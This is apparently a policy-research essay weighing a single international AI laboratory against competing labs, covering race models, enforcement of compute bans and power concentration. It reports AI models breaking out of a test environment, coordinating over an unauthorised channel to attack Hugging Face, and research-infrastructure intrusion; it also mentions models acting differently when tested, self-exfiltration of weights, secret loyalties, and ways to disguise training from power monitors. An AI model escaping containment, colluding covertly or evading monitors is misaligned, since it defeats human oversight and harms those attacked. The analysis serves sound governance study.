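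The case for a single laboratory is also stronger if the loser of the race can contribute to a disaster. In the original model only the winner can cause one, but Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's precautions affect everyone's safety too, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests during the race. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because being careful still slows it down but has less effect on the total risk. If both states' precautions matter equally, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each takes half the precautions it would have taken in the original model (unless µ was high enough for complete safety). Merging the two projects would remove this problem.

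But a monopoly excludes some parties, and those that fall behind may take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing chose the unsafe option more often, though they also responded to their opponent's last move. Heads of state might behave differently from volunteers in a game. In the strategic model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of this work, a wider gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A laboratory that excluded a hostile power could therefore be more dangerous than one that excluded a friendly country.

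### Slowing down without merging

Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, real companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge.

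Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, but by only 5% if both slowed to the pace at which safety improves, which is half as fast (the figures are invented). If racing carried a constant annual chance of disaster, both firms would be better off going slowly once that chance exceeded about 5%. Each might still race because it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the danger is low, that either racing or restraint can last when it is intermediate, and that racing by both firms stops being stable when it is high.

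Two profit-seeking firms can therefore restrain themselves, at least in theory, if they think the danger is high enough. This is harder if a firm can keep a new AI model secret for a while, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Outside evaluators would help by making progress harder to hide, whereas in the 2013 model more information often increases the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among several labs, each of which gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger it creates. The model covers the period from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. In its illustrative figures, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. A common limit on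 how much computing power each lab spends on improving its models lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%.

The 75% is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, so these figures don't independently confirm its estimates. The rule that produces the 6% is also extreme, since labs would use only 0.06% of their computing power to make models more capable. If Gan starts from a risk of 25%, the rule lowers it to about 4%.

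Under Gan's equations, a single lab would choose the same speed as labs under the common rule and have the same 6% risk. The benefit comes from ending the competition, which states could do either by merging the labs or by binding them all to one speed limit. A merger would have the advantage of giving officials fewer sites to watch.

But a single laboratory would go slowly only if its owners were patient. The 6% risk is for owners who think each month of delay reduces the project's value by 0.25%. If they think it loses 2.75% a month, the same equations give a risk of 33%. At 8.3%, the laboratory would go as fast as three racing companies and have the same 75% risk. Its owners might become that impatient if, for example, they thought a secret project had an 8% chance each month of finishing first and making theirs worthless. Much of a monopoly's safety therefore depends on whether its owners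 trust the ban to prevent secret projects.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and also broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure. They communicated through unauthorized channels and exploited weaknesses in their shared infrastructure.

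METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages there and concludes that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

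OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs that its models were breaking out of tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour that led to the attack had appeared in the company's research environment in May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI has since promised tighter network controls, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central incident response team.

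OpenAI, a leading AI company, failed to contain its own models, but competition may not have been the reason. Haste could explain why it did not act on the warnings, but so could overconfidence or a badly organised security team. OpenAI calls the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, and a monopoly would have to solve both problems. A monopoly would also have to test its models' hacking skills, perhaps with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The complete isolation planned for MAGIC would make a break-out much harder, although OpenAI had also thought its models were isolated.

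The incident also gives little support to the idea that rivals expose each other's mistakes. After an internal investigation, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible and asked for compromised credentials to be revoked. They already had been, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, because the victim had acted before OpenAI knew of its role.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate but set the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that investigators need to be able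 to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour if an investigation is to be thorough. States could guarantee this access in the charter of a joint laboratory, or in a law that applied to every company.

Some companies later paused work voluntarily. This counts against the strongest version of the racing argument, in which no competitor can ever risk stopping. But stopping after an embarrassing accident is easier than stopping because one might happen, and a company that chooses to pause can also choose when to resume. In Gan's model, one company's restraint would achieve fairly little. If one of three labs slowed to the speed that the common rule would require, the other two would reduce the share of their computing power that they use to improve models only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%,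 about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that bound all three.

### Safeguards inside one project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a 2025 report by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, proposes seven safeguards to help a single developer avoid misjudging its own systems. The report concerns a project run by the US government, but an international laboratory would have many of the same weaknesses. It is based partly on interviews with experts, and nobody has tried all seven safeguards together in an AI project.

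The first weakness is that technical staff may see a danger long before the leadership hears of it. Staff would therefore report to the leadership at regular intervals, and also whenever the project increased its effective computing power by a set amount or a model showed a listed dangerous ability. They would send urgent warnings through a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took from nine and a half hours to less than one.

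Staff may also be afraid to speak up, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects a project in a hurry to favour people who give reassuring answers. She recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and a formal process for resolving disagreements, modelled on the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Someone else could present the objection to keep the employee anonymous.

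Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Continuing the pause would require a written justification within perhaps an hour and then approval from increasingly senior people. The person on duty to carry out orders to halt would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A saboteur could also use this power to stop work, which is one reason longer pauses would need senior approval.

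The developers would have to present safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. They would need one before training began, after the main stage of training, before staff used the model for their own research, and before anyone gave it access to more systems. A board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress would vote on each case, and approval would need more than a simple majority. Auditors and a separate team of risk analysts would check the work, so that the people managing a danger were not the only ones measuring it. Other staff would prepare for crises abroad, develop ways to verify an international agreement, and decide how much of the research AI systems could do by themselves.

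Some of these safeguards might have helped OpenAI in July. A report in May that a model was breaking out of its tests would have gone to auditors as well as managers, and a worried engineer could have stopped the work. But the safeguards work only if somebody recognises the behaviour as dangerous.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that developers may not be able to make convincing safety cases for much more advanced systems before they have to decide whether to train them. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A monopoly could pause without losing its lead to a less careful company, but the leaders of an American project would still fear losing it to China. An international laboratory would reduce that fear only if China were a member or obeyed the ban.

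### One set of weights

A single laboratory would have fewer models to guard than several would. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance (an invented figure) of having their best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. One laboratory with the same security would have a 10% chance, and it could probably afford better security.

The theft would matter much more, though. When several companies have similar models, a thief who copies one joins a race that is already under way, but under a ban the thief would go from having no frontier model to having the best one in the world. The laboratory would again face a rival, and that rival would be breaking the law. In the 2013 model, a theft that became known would cut the laboratory's lead to almost nothing, and its precautions would disappear.

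The thief would still need chips to run the model and many more to train a successor, so controls on hardware would limit the damage, though less so if the stolen model could do AI research on a modest number of chips. MacAskill's proposal to divide encrypted weights among the founding countries would protect the stored file, but the laboratory would still have to decrypt the weights to use them, unless engineers found a practical way to use them while encrypted. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently capable system might also copy its own weights to outside computers before its training was complete.

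Joint ownership makes security harder because the partners may try to steal from each other. Belfield handles this in an American-led partnership by putting the AI clusters in the United States and letting American security agencies protect the buildings, networks and staff. Allies might have limited access to the most advanced AI, as they do to the technology of the F-35 fighter. That could work for Britain or Japan, but China would be unlikely to accept an arrangement in which its main rival held the only copy of the AI and vetted everyone who could see it.

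Siddiqui, McGurk and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which research is safe to share with a rival. They consider whether a joint project would advance dangerous abilities, reveal secrets or give either side a chance to do harm. They suggest that shared protocols and methods of verifying agreements are the most suitable areas. A laboratory where Americans and Chinese built frontier models together would be close to the opposite kind of project, because part of its purpose would be to advance AI's abilities. Rivals that distrust each other might therefore do better with a joint centre for verification and separate, slower projects, even though this would leave more than one set of model weights to guard.

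The opposite approach would be for labs to immediately publish every discovery about making AI more capable. In Gan's model, this slows them to the same speed as under the common rule, because none can get ahead. This would end the race without a merger, but it would also give the discoveries to every country and group outside the agreement, which the model leaves out.

### Second opinions

The remaining argument for several laboratories is that they can disagree. Different teams may try different ways of controlling AI, and one may succeed where another fails. An engineer who thinks their employer is reckless can leave for a competitor, whereas MAGIC would bar its former staff from taking similar jobs. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep some variety inside a single project by giving each approach to alignment its own team, though all the teams would answer to the same leaders.

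Having several laboratories brings variety, but it also creates more chances for a fatal mistake if each builds its own frontier model. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory in no hurry has a 5% chance of fatally misjudging what it builds. Three such laboratories, making independent mistakes, would have a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe. To bring that down to the 5% risk of a single laboratory, they would have to catch about two-thirds of each other's fatal mistakes in time. If they all used similar methods, their mistakes would tend to coincide, which would bring the combined risk closer to 5%, but they would also be less likely to notice what the others had missed.

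On safety alone, this favours one laboratory over three if its owners are patient and its weights are secure. If either condition fails, several laboratories under a strict common speed limit may be safer, because one theft or one reckless management would have less effect. An open race between several laboratories is the worst case in most of these models.

A single laboratory could also get second opinions without having rivals, by paying independent teams to look for flaws in its safety cases and giving them the access that METR wants. The teams' independence would need protection from the laboratory, because a team that lost its access would have no other frontier developer to study.

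## Whether a ban on unsanctioned projects could be detected and enforced

A single laboratory can take its time only if its owners believe that nobody is secretly building a rival. A halt depends on the same belief, because no government will hold back its own companies for long if it suspects that other governments are not holding back theirs. Whether inspectors could justify that belief depends mostly on how small a forbidden project can be. They would easily find a data centre that used as much electricity as a city, but they could miss one that fitted in a shipping container.

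### Why the proposals police chips

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues add that officials can count chips and calculate how much computing they can do. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

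Some proposed bans set compute thresholds that limit the total number of operations in a training run. Some also limit the speed of a cluster, which determines how quickly its owner could break the first limit. *A Narrow Path* prohibits training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, so the fastest legal cluster would need about three years to reach the training limit. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, has the same training limit but allows clusters ten times as fast, which could reach it in about four months. Both training limits are a thousand times higher than the one in the MIRI treaty, so fewer people could break them, but developers could legally build much more capable models.

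Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs for inspectors: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and preventing misuse of the chips they know about. Most of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed pay more attention to misuse than to finding and tracking chips.

### Counting the chips

The simplest tool is a register in which owners declare their chips. Dishonest owners could leave theirs out, but governments can compare the register with the sales records of the few companies that make chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has done a rough version of this from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and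 unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number of unexplained chips to about a million. Finding the chips is harder than finding their owners. Epoch has located data centres that hold only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large ones.

Governments could demand records that Epoch cannot see. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of *AI 2040*. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure, about 99%, for the share of AI computing power in large data centres that countries could declare. The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's chips, and there will be more chips by 2029, when the agreement in *AI 2040* begins. *Plan A*, a note on further research by the AI Futures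 team, describes the team's model of covert projects as a "current best guess".

New chips are easier to track. Inspectors could follow each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. Successful tracking would keep new chips out of hidden sites, so inspectors would need to search for those sites only once, when the treaty began. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at the handful of plants that make frontier chips.

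Smuggling shows how difficult that search could be. American export controls already forbid the sale of the best chips to China, but smugglers have used shell companies and labelled their shipments as tea or toys. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes one $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, and cites a Chinese start-up founder's 2024 estimate that China had more than 100,000 H100s. A treaty would require each chip to be tracked after its sale, which export controls did not, so tracking might work better than this record suggests. However, chips that have already been smuggled would be among the hardest to find.

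### Searching for hidden data centres

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, and cooling equipment is the best sign that a building is a data centre. In one test, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (MW) in a set of satellite images and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten explain what an observer could see at each size. The times in this table assume that each chip does a thousand trillion useful operations a second:

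| H100 chips in one place | What gives them away | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW of power and a very large cooling system | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW and cooling towers unusual for such a small building | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since they fit in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

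Electricity records would also make large data centres easier to find than small ones. The world had between about 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But it had 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much power. Inspectors would also need help from electricity companies, which a cheating government could order to lie. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but the same government could close its airspace.

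The table describes sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceal 10,000 chips and perhaps 100,000, though with difficulty. Their figure for what satellites can detect comes from a single study that used public images, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

### Watching the declared chips

Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and stay permanently. They could also have the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand such an inspection anywhere, and the host country may not refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

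An inspector who looks at a chip cannot see what it is calculating, and companies do not want outsiders to read their code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways around this:

- The chip keeps a secure log of its own work. This could give the most exact record, but a country would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed or altered, and owners might have to replace older ones.
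- A device on the network copies the data that chips send each other and checks it against what the operator has declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, although the strongest would need redesigned hardware.
- Sensors measure electricity use while trusted computers repeat a sample of the declared work. If the declared work doesn't explain all the power, the site may be doing something else as well.

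None of these was ready in July 2025. Baker and colleagues expected then that operators could probably get around all three until researchers made substantial progress. A year later, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the technology for *AI 2040* was one or two years away. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

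Among detection methods, power monitoring has made the most measurable progress. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate at high power, pause to exchange results, and start again, about once a second. The site's electricity use therefore rises and falls in a regular cycle, which is absent when the chips run finished models for customers. The cycle's timing drifts as chips overheat or networks become congested, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tracks it with a method used in sonar. In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm in 1% of cases.

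Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to hide the beat. The only one that succeeded was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. In its strongest form, this hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, an operator using this method needed 93–267% more computing power to train an equally good model.

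The electricity data came from a simulation, so the method still needs a trial at a real data centre. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. The day-long test gave a false alarm 0.1% of the time. If inspectors monitored 1,000 honest data centres and one that was secretly training with the best disguise, they would expect about one false alarm a day and have an 87% chance of a true one. Any particular alarm would be slightly more likely to be false than true, so it would justify sending an inspector but not imposing sanctions.

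Under the MIRI treaty, the fallback is to switch off chips when inspectors cannot identify what they are being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort because the inspectors control the building that holds all the chips.

A treaty might also require much more than a limit on training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists safety tests, their results and the uses of finished models among the things states may want to verify. Checking every use of a model would require extensive access and very tight security, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI and Lisa Thiergart. They want companies to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites so inspectors learn fewer secrets.

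### Informants, interviews and spies

Baker and colleagues also describe three methods that depend on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. None needs new technology, so Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be critical if governments have to verify an agreement soon.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Similar rewards might well expose a secret project at a company. An engineer in a secret government project would have more to fear and might believe in the work, so the chance of a leak would depend on how many people knew and how loyal they were.

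Interviewers could look for inconsistencies between employees' stories. Lie detectors might show which people to question again, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, follow payments for chips, and track where leading researchers work, all without the other country's consent. However, they often cannot share their evidence, which makes it harder to persuade a third country that someone has cheated.

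All three methods will become weaker if AI systems take over most AI research. A secret project now needs experts as well as chips, but with a capable enough AI system it might need only the chips, a power supply and a few trusted people to look after them.

### How a fixed limit erodes

Because algorithms keep improving, a limit that stays the same allows more capable models every year. Suppose that an ability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit is 10²⁴, a hundred times lower. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the ability will fit under the limit after

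log(100) / log(*r*) years.

Estimates that Epoch AI and MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in December 2025 range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, which gives very different answers:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the ability fits under the limit | Years if progress slows to a tenth of that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 42 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 26 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 11 |

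Some of this range probably comes from measuring different things. Reproducing an ability that another developer has already achieved is much cheaper than achieving it first, especially if a stronger model can provide training examples. During a halt, nobody would be training stronger models for others to copy, so the slower rates may be a better guide to abilities that no model has yet. Copies of today's best models could still become cheap very quickly.

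Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. Today a cheat with 10,000 hidden chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. After 4.2 years of algorithmic progress at the 3-fold rate, it could train an equally capable model in the same time with 100 chips, which fit in one container. The disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested requires extra computing power, but progress at that rate would offset it in about seven to fourteen months.

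For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks an agreement between countries that distrust each other will become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of computer a university owns. He wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within "a few decades". At the faster rates in the table, governments might have only a few years.

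### Why some drafts restrict research

The MIRI treaty restricts research on better training methods for this reason. Scher guesses that if such research became a crime, the effort put into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The last column of the table shows the effect if progress also slowed to a tenth of its earlier rate. That is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers could try the most promising ideas first, so a tenth of the effort would produce more than a tenth of the progress. But even a much smaller slowdown would give inspectors several more years.

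Research is far easier to hide than a large training run. Scher cites a study by a MIRI colleague, Peter Barnett, of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and the MIRI treaty would require registration only for clusters of more than 16. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret group would eventually need more chips, and inspectors would then have a better chance of finding it.

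Scher lists 28 ways to check that people obey restrictions on research or to make violations less likely. At known AI companies, governments could have full-time auditors, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI programs could read the companies' code and alert a person only when they found something suspicious. Inspectors could also examine training runs on declared chips for unfamiliar methods. A group that had secretly found a better algorithm could not then use it on the world's largest clusters, although it could still use it on hidden ones.

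Testers could examine models for abilities that the permitted computing power does not explain. The results would not prove that anyone had cheated, because researchers cannot predict well what a given amount of training will produce, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

These methods could greatly change how scientists work. Researchers in sensitive areas might have to register their plans, get approval before publishing, and work in secure rooms on computers that record what they do. Scher also discusses lie detectors and sting operations. He warns that a government could use such powers to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials might block harmless work because it is hard to predict where research will lead.

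According to Astral Codex Ten, modest measures could slow the fall in computing requirements, but stopping it entirely might take measures that seem authoritarian, or slower economic growth overall. The AI Futures team expects that a version of its plan that mainly limits computing power instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. This version would leave most researchers unrestricted, but its limit would become outdated sooner.

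### Training in many places at once

The table of facility sizes assumes that all the chips are in one place, but developers are learning to spread training over many sites with slower connections between them. Under the MIRI treaty, 63 clusters of 16 H100s, about a thousand chips in total, could all stay unregistered. Without communication delays, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. In practice, exchanging results would slow them down, but satellites would not detect any of the sites.

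The group would still have to get a thousand chips, so tracking chips is a better defence than looking for buildings. Sastry and colleagues also suggest limiting how fast chips can send data to each other, which would make it harder to combine many of them. A group that used ordinary gaming cards might avoid both measures. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis and call for future research on whether these cards could be enough for a violation.

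### Open models and further training

A ban cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. So if an open model became good enough at AI research, someone could run copies of it as a research team on a small hidden cluster.

Scher considers chips that would run only approved models. Film and software companies have tried similar technology against piracy, with poor results, and the restriction would not work on chips outside the monitoring system. Governments would do better to keep unapproved models from becoming public.

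Developers can also improve an existing model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes successful behaviour more likely. A limit that covered only the original training would miss this. Of the four drafts whose limits Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI treaty sets a separate compute limit for later training, 10²³ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, and the other two drafts have neither rule.

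Even the MIRI limit would be hard to enforce. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach it in about ten weeks. On a declared cluster, a meter designed to detect the regular pattern of ordinary training might not detect reinforcement learning, because much of that work consists of having the model produce attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering customers' queries. Inspectors would probably have to examine the code or the model's outputs, which companies are especially reluctant to reveal.

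### A member state that cheats

A government that has signed the treaty could be the hardest violator to catch, because it controls the police, the airspace and the electricity companies. It could also set chips aside before joining and never declare them.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American free-market think tank R Street Institute, opposes any binding agreement between Washington and Beijing partly for this reason. The institute points out that the Soviet Union secretly began a huge biological weapons programme immediately after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and that Japan left the naval treaties in 1934 after the other members had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. Diplomats could at least measure a battleship's tonnage, and the institute sees no equivalent for AI.

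Chips are a fairly good equivalent as long as dangerous AI needs many of them. The Soviet Union evaded the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty had no inspectors, so its failure does not show that a treaty with inspectors would fail. If 100 chips are ever enough to build dangerous AI, the comparison with biological weapons will become much more accurate, because a container of chips would be about as hard to find as a secret biological laboratory.

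How much harm the hidden chips could do depends on whether lawful projects keep advancing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep up with the lawful ones. But in *AI 2040* the lawful projects keep improving for most of that time, with far more chips. Under a complete halt, a secret project would have to overtake only the models that existed when the halt began, so a halt needs better detection than a slowdown does.

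Governments may also have more to fear from the agreement openly breaking down than from a secret project winning the race. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's own analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Detection helps only if governments respond. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what the response should be or how strong it must be to deter cheating, and answering those questions is at least as hard as finding the chips.

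The mildest response is to stop selling the offender chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing. This would be a serious threat to most countries, but it would take effect slowly because they would keep the chips they already had. It would also give them a reason to build their own chip industries, which Sastry and colleagues list among the risks of controlling compute. If several countries succeeded, the treaty could no longer rely on the small number of suppliers that makes chips possible to track.

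Engineers might be able to build enforcement into the chips. In one scheme, a chip stops working unless its owner regularly renews its licence, so the inspectorate could close a site by refusing to renew the licences of the chips there. In another, several parties must approve a risky training run before the chips will carry it out. Either would be far safer than bombing a data centre. However, many existing chips lack the necessary security, and a country that makes its own chips could leave it out. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action of this kind, because a single government with the power to switch off chips could use it to cripple a competitor.

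Wider economic sanctions and visa bans would come next. They could badly damage a small economy. The United States and China would be harder to coerce, because the countries imposing the sanctions would suffer too, and because a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might accept a few years of lost trade.

Sabotage or an air strike could stop a project faster if the attacker knew where it was. A register showing that 50,000 chips were missing would be alarming, but it would not show where they were. The attack might also come too late. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Bombing it afterwards would not destroy a copy of the model kept elsewhere, though it would do more to prevent the next, larger training run.

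This is a good reason to set the limit well below the amount of computation that governments consider dangerous. If the danger began at 10²⁷ FLOP (an invented figure), the same hidden cluster would need about three years to reach it. Governments would have time to request an inspection, argue about the results and try sanctions. With a limit just below the dangerous level, they would have to treat each suspicious reading as an emergency. The margin would shrink as algorithms improved, so the pressure to act quickly would grow unless governments lowered the limit.

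A mistaken attack is the greatest danger in enforcing the ban. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that it did not have, and evidence of a secret AI project could be much weaker, perhaps a few missing chips and an odd pattern of electricity use. Data centres are already targets in war; Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. An attack on one in China or the United States would be far more dangerous. The MIRI treaty would require the attacker to explain its limited aims, but the country under attack might not believe it and could respond with nuclear weapons. The threat of force is therefore less believable against China and the United States, the two countries closest to building superintelligence, than against small countries.

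## Whether a monopoly laboratory would concentrate power dangerously

If states enforced the ban, one organisation would have the strongest AI in the world and nobody else could lawfully catch up. The objection is that whoever controlled this laboratory might be able to rule everyone. Its governing board might do so, or its leading member state, its director or a group of its staff might take over the laboratory first. This could happen even if the AI did exactly what its operators told it to do.

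A monopoly laboratory would not necessarily become tyrannical. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Forethought has done the most detailed work on both questions.

### How a laboratory could become a government

Someone has to decide what rules and values an AGI follows. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say, including where the written rules are unclear. If AI then speeds up AI research enough, superintelligence soon follows, and the board controls that too. Such a project might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence.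 Governments would regain power only if the project chose to return it.

Forethought admits that this is speculative. If competitors catch up within months, or if new factories take years to build, the project will be rich and influential but still subject to existing governments. A successful ban would remove the first limit by keeping competitors from catching up.

Joint ownership protects against this danger less than one might expect, because it would make the laboratory harder to resist from outside. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can take the company over. A single country has no government above it, but other countries could threaten it with war or refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment. They would find it harder to threaten a consortium that included most of the military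 powers and the whole chip industry. The safety of an international laboratory would therefore depend on its internal controls.

### How a few people could take control

People who want to seize a state normally need soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this protection. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* examines this problem, and its earlier *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why a monopoly could make it worse.

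One reason a monopoly laboratory might concentrate power dangerously is that it can keep its best model to itself. Companies that compete for customers have to sell something close to their best model, so many people get to use it. The director of a monopoly might have thousands of copies of its best model working on a plan while the police and the courts had nothing comparable.

Another danger is secret loyalty. A developer might train a model to serve one person's interests while it behaves normally for everyone else. Experts at rival companies have the skill to notice this and a commercial reason to expose it, but under a monopoly there would be fewer of them. If the model helped train its successors, it might also pass the loyalty on to them. The strict compartmentalization and prison sentences proposed for MAGIC would keep thieves out but would also help conspirators inside avoid discovery.

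A single project would probably also work more closely with the government. A president can deal personally with one project much more easily than with five, and the project would gain access to the government's other resources. The project and the government would then be less able to restrain each other.

One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would also make it much easier for misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control those systems. If so, a laboratory that made a coup more likely would lose some of the safety it gained by ending the race.

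### What the monopoly would have to gain

Suppose that a monopoly cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 12% and raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 4% to 10% (all invented figures). If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, the total risk falls from 24% to 22%, so the monopoly is slightly better. But if the chance of takeover started at only 8%, the same proportional cut would bring it to 4.8%, and the total risk would rise from 12% to almost 15%.

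Forethought's analysis reaches roughly this conclusion. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and its best guess is that putting all Western AGI development into one project is "probably net bad". That judgment is tentative, but the analysis argues more firmly that nobody should be very confident that a single project would be good.

They also expect a Western monopoly to do little for safety. China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model, and regulation could slow the Western companies without a merger. This argument applies much less to a laboratory that China joined or a ban that it obeyed. Their argument about power applies more strongly, since no outside project would be left to compete with the laboratory.

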